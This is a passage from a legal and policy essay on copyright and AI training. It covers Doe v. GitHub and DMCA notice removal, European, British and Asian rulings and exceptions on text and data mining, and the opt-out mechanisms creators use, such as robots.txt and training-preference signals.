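The function rearranges titles for a library catalogue, so that "The Waves" becomes "Waves, The". A coding assistant trained on this file might suggest everything from `def` onwards, with `title` changed to `name`. The code would work the same, but whoever accepted it would not know that Quill wrote it or that she wanted her notice kept. If she had chosen the GPL, they also would not know that distributing their program might require them to publish its source code.

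A function this short may not be original enough for copyright or count as a substantial portion of Quill's software. Programmers have complained about longer passages. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, showed that Copilot would produce large parts of his copyleft matrix code without his copyright notice. Alex Graveley, who had led Copilot's development, answered that the code was similar but different.

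Training only on permissively licensed code, as BigCode did with the first version of The Stack, avoids the copyleft problem but not the credit problem, because the MIT licence also requires a notice.

### Doe v. GitHub

The programmers filed a proposed class action anonymously in San Francisco. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American statute, and made a long list of other claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that they did not accuse the companies of infringing copyright in the new code.

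Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the programmers' claims in May 2023, including fraud, negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He kept the claims that the companies had removed copyright management information from the code and had broken its open-source licences. After further amendments, the programmers had one DMCA claim and two contract claims left. Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim in June 2024 because Copilot's suggestions were not identical to the programmers' code. He then let them appeal that ruling before he dealt with the contract claims.

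The contract claims fit the grievance better, since the programmers set their conditions in the licences. But a programmer who gave code away would struggle to put a figure on the loss, whereas the DMCA allows set damages without proof of loss.

### Section 1202(b)

Section 1202(b) of the DMCA forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, or distributing copies of a work knowing that this information has been removed. A person violates it only if they also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that their act will help someone infringe copyright or conceal an infringement. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, includes this second requirement in his slides on the GitHub case.

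Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. In their first complaint, the programmers noted that Copilot had about 1.2 million users. They assumed that each user had received one suggestion that lacked the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms, and counted each omission as a violation. At the minimum rate, the resulting 3.6 million violations come to $9 billion.

The appeal was about whether the output has to be identical to the original. In *Appellants' Opening Brief*, the programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), argued that the statute contains no such requirement and that several other district judges had refused to add one. Under Tigar's rule, they said, anyone could strip the notice from a work and escape liability by making one cosmetic change. That seems right, since someone who cuts an author's name from a novel has removed it even if he also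 moves a comma. The rule would also be unusually helpful to Copilot, which often produced memorised code with slight changes when its filter for public code was on.

In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the technology industry groups Chamber of Progress and CCIA answered that the law forbids removing a notice from an existing copy but does not require anyone to put one on a new work. Infringing works rarely carry the original author's notice, so the programmers' reading could allow a DMCA claim in almost any infringement suit. Plaintiffs could then claim damages for each violation instead of each work, without registering their copyright and perhaps without facing a fair use defence. The groups called this a "super-copyright". EFF feared that a freestanding right to be credited could let people threaten a parodist or reviewer whose copying was lawful.

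The companies did not defend a strict identicality rule either. They called it a straw man and said the requirement was actual removal from an existing work. Saveri and colleagues treated this as a concession that Tigar had been wrong.

Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note, proposes keeping the identicality rule for language models specifically. Doing so would limit liability to exact matches, where the removal is clear and the developer could have prevented it. Bersh compares this limit to the DMCA's allowance for broadcasters when including copyright management information is not technically feasible. The rule would be clear to developers, but changing `title` to `name` would be enough to avoid liability.

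ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists briefs from other creators and advocacy groups on both sides. The Authors Guild and associations of book and news publishers supported the programmers. The Authors Alliance and a group of law professors supported the companies, so some of the groups that care most about the freedom to reuse other people's work opposed the open-source programmers.

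### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 11 February 2026. The judges asked how to draw the legal lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026). MLex's *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) described the panel as sceptical of the programmers. The programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, argued that the companies strip the information twice, when they train the model and again when it produces code, according to a report quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

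The court ruled for the companies on 16 September. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had the right to sue. But he held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright management information, rather than removing it from existing copies of their code. The programmers needed to allege facts showing removal, and a missing notice on similar code was not enough.

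This makes identicality much less important. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, and that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), written for EFF, calls the ruling "a big win" for internet users and programmers. The programmers who sued lost, but those who reuse other people's code or use Copilot may well agree with EFF.

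The idea of a new work fits poorly with the programmers' strongest examples, in which they said Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim". If a model has memorised Quill's whole file and produces everything except the notice, the result doesn't look very new. A court that thought the model contained a copy of the file might see the omission as removal. But a model that starts generating at `def` has not deleted anything in the ordinary sense, and code models produce near-exact copies of only a small share of their training data.

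The judges did not consider whether the companies had removed the notices before training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the judges held the programmers had forfeited this "input" theory by not giving the court enough notice of it. The programmers' brief had opened by accusing the companies of stripping the files to train Copilot, but the question on appeal was only whether the output had to be identical.

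### Journalists, a 3D artist and music publishers

News publishers in New York have mostly relied on the input theory, with mixed results. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI in November 2024 because she saw no real injury in removing bylines from articles in a private corpus. Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept continue with a similar claim, in which it said OpenAI had used programs that extract an article's main text and leave out the author's name and copyright notice. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein held that a publisher could bring a claim for intentional removal, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*.

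Rakoff and Stein let the claims go forward but did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GitHub ruling does not bind them, and its reasoning barely applies to a program that downloads an article and deletes the byline, because that program is altering an existing copy.

These publishers still have to deal with fair use. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the novelists' DMCA claim against Meta because he had already found the training fair, so Meta had no infringement to conceal. If other judges follow him, a DMCA claim about training will succeed only where the training infringes copyright. That would partly ease the worry about a super-copyright, but it would also give creators little reason to bring the claim.

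A 3D artist in Los Angeles has accused Meta of removing copyright management information from art used for training. A California judge also dismissed that proposed class action but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Music publishers have brought a similar claim against Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic cited the GitHub ruling the day after it came out, and Judge Eumi Lee was due to hear arguments on 21 October, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

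### Responses outside court

In June 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy urged developers to leave GitHub. It stopped using the site for its own projects and said it would not accept new member projects without a long-term plan to leave. It had asked GitHub and Microsoft why, if training on anyone's code was lawful, they had not trained Copilot on the code for Windows and Office. The question highlights the unequal exchange that copyleft was designed to prevent, though it does not prove that the training was unlawful, since a company can have good reasons to keep its own code private. The campaign has not visibly slowed GitHub, which reported more than 180 million developers in 2025.

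GitHub has responded with a filter and a feature called code referencing. When turned on, the filter blocks suggestions that match public code over about 150 characters. Users who allow matches can see links to the files that contain the same code, along with any licences GitHub has found. GitHub says less than 1 percent of suggestions match public code. Figures on how many people use the filter or follow the links are hard to find.

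Code referencing would help Quill if Copilot reproduced her function exactly and the user checked the match. It would miss a reworded version, and the user would still have to add the notice. Popular code also appears in many repositories, sometimes under the wrong licence, so a list of matches may not show who wrote it first.

BigCode let programmers enter their GitHub username on a website to see which of their repositories were in its training dataset, The Stack, and then request on GitHub that they be removed from the next release. About 90 users and organisations had done so by the November 2023 deadline for the second version, up from nine for the first. BigCode also asked people who had downloaded The Stack to update to the latest version. Removal could not change a model already trained on the code, and it did not help programmers who wanted credit rather than exclusion. For them,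 BigCode released a tool that searches a model's training data for the source of its output.

### Coding agents

In 2022 Copilot mostly finished code that a person was typing. Coding agents now write whole features, and many open-source developers use them, though that doesn't mean they approve of how the tools were built. GitHub also gives Copilot free to maintainers of popular projects, so some of the people whose code trained it get something back. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that AI developers only take, but a poor one to copyleft authors, who asked for shared source code and not a subscription.

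Agents may even revive the legal argument that the programmers lost. An agent can search the web, open Quill's file and paste her function into a customer's project. Pasting the function without its notice would drop the notice from an existing copy, which is much closer to what section 1202(b) forbids than generating similar code from the model's weights. The programmers would still have to prove intent and the link to infringement.

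Copyleft has another problem that credit would not solve. A company that dislikes the GPL can ask an agent to write a replacement for a GPL library from the library's documentation and tests. Copyright doesn't protect what a program does, so companies could always write such replacements, but it used to take skilled people months. The agent may have been trained on the library, which makes it harder to show that the new version is independent, but the library's author would still have to find copied expression in it.

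Code that an agent writes largely alone may also have no copyright in the United States, where the law requires a human author. A GPL notice on such code might then be unenforceable. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are responding by documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. Open-source projects can't rely on trade secrets because they have to publish their code.

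Some projects have restricted AI-written contributions instead. In 2024 Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them, partly over copyright. NetBSD, another free operating system, presumes that such code is tainted and requires written approval to add it. Both rules rely on contributors to be honest about how they wrote their code.

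## Copyright exceptions and court rulings in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia

Unlike the United States, the European Union and Japan have specific copyright exceptions for automated analysis. Japan passed its exception in 2018 and the EU followed in 2019, a few years before image generators reached the public. Lawyers there argue mainly about whether training fits the wording and what copyright owners must do to opt out. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research and Australia has none, so a company generally needs licences to train on copyrighted work in either country, though it can avoid them by training elsewhere.

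### The European Union's two exceptions

The European exceptions come from a 2019 directive, which each member state writes into its own law. They permit text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to "generate information" such as patterns and correlations. For example, a researcher who counts how often newspapers mention inflation has to copy the newspapers onto a computer first. Without an exception, that copying could infringe copyright even if nobody read the copies.

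For scientific research, Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy anything they can lawfully access and keep the copies to check their results. Copyright owners cannot prohibit this, even by contract. A research organisation does not qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, but they must have lawful access to the works and may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. Unlike Article 3, it lets copyright owners refuse by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online.

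The fox illustrator therefore cannot stop a German university from copying her online portfolio for research. She can stop a Berlin start-up from copying it to build a commercial generator only if she has reserved her rights. If she posted the drawings in 2015 and never reserved her rights because she hadn't heard of the directive, the start-up can copy them without paying her.

The definition of text and data mining in the EU's 2019 copyright directive is broad enough to cover AI training, which extracts patterns from text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rightsholders' reservations under Article 4 of the directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training. Many creators argue, perhaps correctly, that legislators in 2019 were thinking of search and statistics, not software that writes competing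 novels.

### The photographer's case against LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found his pictures in LAION's data and asked the organisation to remove them. LAION's lawyers refused and sent him an invoice. In April 2023 he sued in Hamburg over a photograph that a stock photo agency had displayed on its website. The case concerned the copy LAION had downloaded to check the picture against its caption.

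The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because Article 3 covered the copying. The judges thought that compiling a dataset could count as research even though it produces no findings, since later research depends on it and LAION gave the dataset away. Commercial developers also used the dataset, but the judges did not think this changed LAION's purpose. Kneschke could not show that a company controlled LAION and got preferential access to its work.

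As the law firm REVERA notes, this left the commercial exception undecided, but the judges did comment on it. The agency's terms of use, in ordinary English, banned automated programs from copying the site's content. The judges were inclined to treat that ban as machine-readable. They thought it would be odd to let developers build software that understands ordinary language and then excuse them from using it to read such a ban.

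Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, holding that LAION could rely on both exceptions. It took a stricter view of reservations, saying that one is machine-readable only if software can recognise it and act on it automatically, using the technology available when the copying took place. LAION had copied the photograph in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that crawlers could then interpret a reservation written as a sentence. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

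Under this ruling, a valid reservation must be explicit, in place before the copying, and in a form that the software of the time can process. A reservation in terms of use that was invalid in 2021 might therefore be valid in 2026, when ordinary chatbots can read such terms. The test is still hard on creators, who have to prove what crawlers could do years earlier. Photographers who sell through agencies also depend on the agency to get the wording and format right.

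Neither court decided whether a company may train a model on Kneschke's photograph, because LAION had only compiled a dataset. A company that used LAION's links to download the picture would normally have to rely on the exception in Article 4, which would not apply if the rights had been validly reserved.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich in November 2024 over nine sets of song lyrics. OpenAI accepted that it had trained on the lyrics but denied that the model contained copies of them. It argued that a model stores no particular text and only reflects what it has learned from its whole training corpus, and that users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced.

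The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Its reasoning on the model went roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT returned long passages of the lyrics when users simply asked for the words of a named song.
2. The passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the lyrics had to be in the weights in some form.
3. European law covers copying in any form. An MP3 file also stores a song as numbers that nobody can hear without software.
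4. So the model contains copies of the lyrics.

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges did not require GEMA to identify which weights held each song. That seems reasonable, since nobody can do this yet.

OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. According to Förster (2026), a German law professor, the court divided the process into stages. The exception can cover preparing the training data, such as splitting text into tokens. It does not cover memorisation, because keeping the lyrics in a model goes beyond extracting information from them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

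This division is awkward for developers, because they cannot know in advance exactly which works a model will memorise. A developer could lawfully copy a million songs and still infringe the copyright in a few hundred of them by the end of training. The ruling also helps famous songwriters more than most creators, whose work models are unlikely to memorise because it appears online too rarely.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT's garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights, because it did not consider the harm serious enough. Lawyers' reactions to the ruling were mixed. Förster reports that some German scholars agree that a model can contain copies, while TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

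According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice because they thought the exception clearly did not apply. That looks overconfident, since the question was new and a Hungarian court had already referred similar ones. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

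On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA in its case against Suno, which makes a music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, Suno may not copy the songs or train on them without permission, and must disclose information about its profits. Suno denies copying the songs directly, though it admitted using "Forever Young" during development. That ruling was not final either.

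### Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photograph licensing company Getty Images had brought against Stability AI. Getty sued in January 2023 and originally made three main copyright claims: that Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, that the model's output reproduced them, and that distributing the model in Britain was itself unlawful.

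Getty dropped the claims about training and output near the end of the trial in June 2025. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and Getty had found no good evidence that Stability had trained the model there. Stability had also blocked the prompts that Getty complained about, so Getty had already got much of what it wanted from the output claim. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted photographs infringes copyright in Britain.

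The remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing and distributing infringing copies. Under this rule, an article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed. Getty argued:

1. Training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed, because training involves copying photographs.
2. So making the model in Britain would have infringed.
3. So the model is an infringing copy, and Stability broke the law by supplying it to people in Britain.

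The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article". But she held that an article must itself be a copy to count as an infringing copy, and Stable Diffusion was not one. Photographs had affected its weights during training, but the weights had never stored them. Getty had not argued that they did.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with imitations of the Getty and iStock watermarks. Smith described this infringement as historic and extremely limited.

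Getty then appealed on the question of infringing copies. The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, supplying a model in Britain could be unlawful even when its developer trained it entirely in the United States. The effect would probably be greatest on models that people download, like Stable Diffusion, because a company that keeps its model on American servers and sends only the outputs to Britain does not obviously import anything.

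### Whether the two rulings conflict

The German and British rulings differ on whether a model is a copy of its training data, but the disagreement is narrower than newspaper readers could easily have concluded. The Munich judges, who held that it can be, were dealing with a model that output lyrics almost word for word. Smith, who held that the model before her was not a copy, was deciding a question about importing an article, and nobody in the case claimed that the model had stored the photographs.

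A British judge might well find a copy in the model after seeing ChatGPT reproduce a song's lyrics, and a Munich judge might reject a photographer's claim if no prompt could recover the picture. Both results would be consistent with the research on memorisation.

The judges still treated model weights differently. The Munich court inferred from the output that the lyrics were present in the model, while Smith thought it mattered that the weights held no stored photographs. Her description is probably not true of all of Stable Diffusion's training data, because researchers have extracted some of the pictures from the model. It may not help a developer in a later case about one of those pictures.

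### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI, but its first case on the subject is nearly over. The claimant, Like Company, is a Hungarian publisher that runs a news site for the area around Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site published a 579-word article about a pop singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to the lake (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). The publisher sued after Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, summarised the article for a user. Like Company says Google trained the chatbot on its articles and repeatedly used them in answers.

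A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. At the hearing, the publisher's lawyer told the judges, "Today, we are deciding the future of quality journalism", according to Courthouse News.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion. Judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. Szpunar thinks the Court should decline to answer the training questions, because nothing in the case shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles and because the publisher relies on a special right over online uses of news, which does not cover training.

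Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on it were provisional. He thinks Article 4 generally permits it. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he would bar developers from using obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries and from breaking through technical protection, and would require them to respect reservations of rights. He accepts reservations made in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. He thinks terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Hamburg's appeal judges took a similar position, but crawlers in 2026 can interpret far more than those of 2021, which favors creators.

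Exceptions in EU law must also pass a three-step test from international treaties. They may cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The test is probably the best legal argument against free training, because developers who train for free do not buy licences. Szpunar thinks training passes the test. He accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but he thinks that individual licences would be expensive to negotiate and that copyright does not protect owners from competition as such. The last point resembles the US Justice Department's objection to market dilution.

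Most of the Advocate General's advice concerns answers that a chatbot writes after fetching articles from the web. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would find copying if the chatbot got around a paywall or another effective barrier to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot may report the facts, because publishers do not own the news. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

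Szpunar thinks these rules would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disagrees. He counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. He also points out that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, which Szpunar acknowledges, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in the search results that bring in its readers. Google can also use another publisher's articles if one refuses.

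This is a serious objection to the advice about answers. It is weaker on training, because websites can refuse that through a separate setting, Google-Extended, and stay in Google's search results. Schrepel's point also applies unevenly. A national newspaper with exclusive reporting has material that Google can't easily replace, while a local site with a story about dolphins usually does not.

The publisher also told the Court that it should not matter where a developer trains a model, since companies could otherwise avoid European copyright by training abroad. The AI Act's preamble similarly states that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect reservations wherever the training happened. However, that is an obligation to regulators, and it does not clearly give an illustrator a copyright claim over training in Texas.

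There was no judgment when the opinion came out. The judges began deliberating that month and had not set a date for one.

### The British reform dispute

British law has allowed text and data mining of copyrighted works since 2014, but only for non-commercial research by people with lawful access to them. In 2022 the government proposed extending this to any purpose, with no way for copyright owners to refuse. It dropped the idea the next year after musicians and publishers protested.

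In December 2024 the new Labour government proposed a compromise modelled on Article 4. Companies could train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had reserved the right, and they would have to disclose more about their training data. Ministers said this would give developers legal certainty and owners more control. Developers and their trade associations warned that companies would otherwise train in the United States, Japan or the EU.

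Creators objected that the change would take away a right they already had and make them opt out to get it back. Almost all the novelists in the Cambridge survey expected to opt out. If that is typical of creators, an opt-out mostly gives developers the works of people who have not heard of it or cannot work out how to use it, and that can hardly be called consent.

In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer behind the 2024 statement against unlicensed training, organised the album. Its 12 track titles spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Newspapers ran a joint front-page campaign on the same day.

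The consultation drew about 11,500 responses. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88 percent wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 percent chose the government's proposal. Because anyone could respond, the results show how well creators had organised but do not measure public opinion.

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments to a data bill. An early version would have required companies with British users to follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models. Later versions focused on making companies disclose which works they had used, which would have helped creators find out about copying they could not otherwise sue over.

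The Lords voted for versions of Kidron's amendment several times in May and June 2025, once by 272 votes to 125. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it each time. Ministers said they did not want to legislate on one part of the question before they had considered the rest. The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became law without the amendment. In return, the government had to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

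In March 2026 a Lords committee called for licensing to come first, with compulsory transparency, and described weakening copyright to attract AI investment as "a very poor bet". In a report the same month, the government abandoned the opt-out proposal, admitted that its evidence on the economic effects was limited and uncertain, and chose to gather more before changing the law. So the exception for non-commercial research still applies, and companies that train AI in Britain still need licences.

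Neither side's economic figures settle the matter. The Lords committee noted that the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023, against £12 billion for the AI sector in 2024. Those figures measure the size of the industries, not what the creative industries would lose if developers trained on their work for free. Public First, a consultancy, estimated that a strict licensing rule could cost Britain £220 billion in growth by 2035 compared with a broad exception. That forecast depends on how much AI development would leave the country and how much of AI's benefit would go with it, since British businesses can use models trained abroad.

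Universities and libraries complained instead that the current exception is too narrow. A hospital researcher who works with a drug company may not be able to tell whether a project is non-commercial. Universities also object to paying publishers for permission to mine research that their own staff wrote. Parliament could fix both problems without creating an exception for chatbot developers, but the long argument about chatbots has delayed that.

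The campaign kept the law unchanged, but that law gives British creators limited protection. Getty dropped its training claim because the training had happened outside the UK, and most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. Unless Getty wins its appeal or Parliament adopts something like Kidron's early amendment, a developer can train a chatbot abroad on British novels and sell it in the UK.

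### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use a work as far as necessary if the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the statute's examples. The idea is that copyright pays authors because people read, watch or listen to their work, and a computer counting words does none of these. Commercial developers can rely on the exception, and copyright owners have no formal way to opt out.

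Japan's exception applies only if the purpose does not include enjoyment of the work and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on both conditions in 2024, after receiving about 25,000 comments on a draft. According to the guidance, a developer loses the exception if it trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. Copying a database that its owner sells for analysis could unreasonably harm the owner. The Agency also warned developers against collecting works from sites they know to be pirated.

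The Japanese rule would let a developer include the illustrator's 500 drawings in a corpus of billions of pictures, but it would probably not let someone fine-tune a generator on her recurring one-eared fox to produce more pictures of it. Imitating only her loose inking would be harder to stop, because Japanese copyright does not protect style either. Whether a use is allowed depends on the developer's purpose, which outsiders can rarely see, and the guidance does not bind judges.

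Some Japanese copyright owners read the country's law as less permissive than its reputation suggests. In October 2025 CODA, an anti-piracy association whose members include anime studios, asked OpenAI to stop using their works to train its video generator Sora 2. It argued that copying that produces recognisable characters requires prior permission, and that letting owners object afterwards is not enough. Three large newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, *Asahi* and *Nikkei*, sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2025. Their cases resemble Like Company's because they concern answers based on retrieved articles, so the courts may not rule on training.

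Singapore's 2021 copyright statute is more favourable to developers. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, including commercial analysis, and copyright owners cannot remove this right by contract. Other Asian countries have not followed. Indian officials have proposed giving developers automatic permission in exchange for compulsory payments.

### Australia

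Australia has neither American-style fair use nor an exception for text and data mining. It permits unlicensed copying only for specific purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting, none of which obviously covers commercial training. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, suggested considering an exception. Authors, musicians and publishers objected strongly, and in October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out.

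Rowland instead asked a group of industry and creative representatives to consider paid collective licensing and a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims. This makes Australia's position one of the clearest, but it has little effect on developers with no computers in the country. The refusal protects authors mainly by preserving their legal rights for future negotiations.

The table gives the position for a developer that trains in each place without a licence.

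| Jurisdiction | May the developer train? | On what condition? | Who must act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, research bodies | Yes, for scientific research | Lawful access | Nobody; owners cannot refuse |
| EU, everyone else | Generally yes | Lawful access and no valid reservation | The owner, by reserving rights |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Lawful access | The developer, by getting a licence for anything else |
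| Japan | Generally yes | No aim of letting people enjoy the works, and no unreasonable harm to owners | The owner, by challenging the use |
| Singapore | Yes | Lawful access | Nobody; owners cannot refuse by contract |
| Australia | Generally no | A licence, unless a narrow existing exception applies | The developer, by getting a licence |

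## Opting out: signals, registries and disclosure of training data

In the EU, a company may train a model on a drawing or a novel unless the owner has objected in a form that software can read. Creators elsewhere also want a way to refuse, whether or not the law obliges developers to respect it. Website owners, start-ups and engineers have developed text files, image tags, a registry and network blocks. Nearly all of these work only if developers cooperate, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they do.

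### Robots.txt

Website owners have used robots.txt since the 1990s, mostly to manage search engines. It is a plain text file at a fixed address on a site, and a cooperative crawler reads it before fetching other pages. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second gives the part of the site it should avoid, where a slash means the whole site. The owner needs separate entries to refuse Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and each new company's crawler. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, now recommends 13 techniques to publishers who want to opt out.

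A crawler can ignore robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, specified in 2022 that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization". PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI no longer promises to follow the file when a ChatGPT user asks the chatbot to open a page. Opening a page for a user is not training, but many publishers object to it just as strongly.

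Many creators also can't use robots.txt because they don't control the sites where their work appears, and OpenAI has called it "an incomplete solution" for this reason. An illustrator who posts on Instagram, for example, cannot edit Instagram's file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists had not known about it or could not change it on the service that hosted their portfolio.

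### One signal for several companies

An IETF working group has spent almost two years trying to agree on a common way to state preferences about AI. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August, defines two categories, AI training and search. An owner could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training but stay in search results. If two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies. A companion draft by Illyes and Thomson (2026) would let owners put the preference in robots.txt or in the information a server sends with each file. IETF minutes show that the group had to remove many contentious terms from the vocabulary, and its members still disagree about how to define AI answers that draw on live web pages.

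On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler design by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt entry, but names a use where the crawler's name would go:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Site owners could use one entry to opt out of AI training by every participating company. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic has begun work and OpenAI promises support within months, but neither has given a date. At Google the entry will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a newspaper that objects only to training would also lose its place in those answers. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training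 opt-out*, writes that existing rules addressed to all crawlers do not count, so every owner who wants to opt out has to add the new entry.

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026) thinks the draft could still become the standard in practice because of the size of the four companies. She also notes that it doesn't cover search or live retrieval, although the industry has shifted its attention to live retrieval.

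Meta has not committed to the signal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for online publishers, calls it "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl's archive. This seems the most serious objection, since a company could keep its own crawler away from a portfolio and still train on someone else's copy of it.

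### Tags, a registry and company forms

DeviantArt introduced "noai" tags in November 2022, when it launched its image generator. The tags, placed in a page's code, signal that developers should not train on the page or its images. Artists at first had to apply them to their own work, but after a day of protest DeviantArt applied them to everything on the site. The downloading program that many people used with LAION's lists skips pictures that carry a noai label in the server's response, though users can turn this off with one setting. The tag never became a formal standard, and the four companies' new signal does not use it. Instructions that site owners make up themselves have even less effect. Sasson notes that Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise.

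Spawning, the start-up behind Have I Been Trained?, also ran a Do Not Train registry. Artists who found their pictures in LAION-5B could add them to the registry or register a whole website. Developers would check their lists of links against the registry and drop the matches. Stability AI and Hugging Face agreed to use it, and by March 2023 it covered more than 80 million works, most of them through agreements with platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Developers can use a registry to remove works from an existing dataset, which they cannot do with robots.txt. But the largest developers did not adopt this one, and because it matched web addresses, it missed copies of a picture at other addresses.

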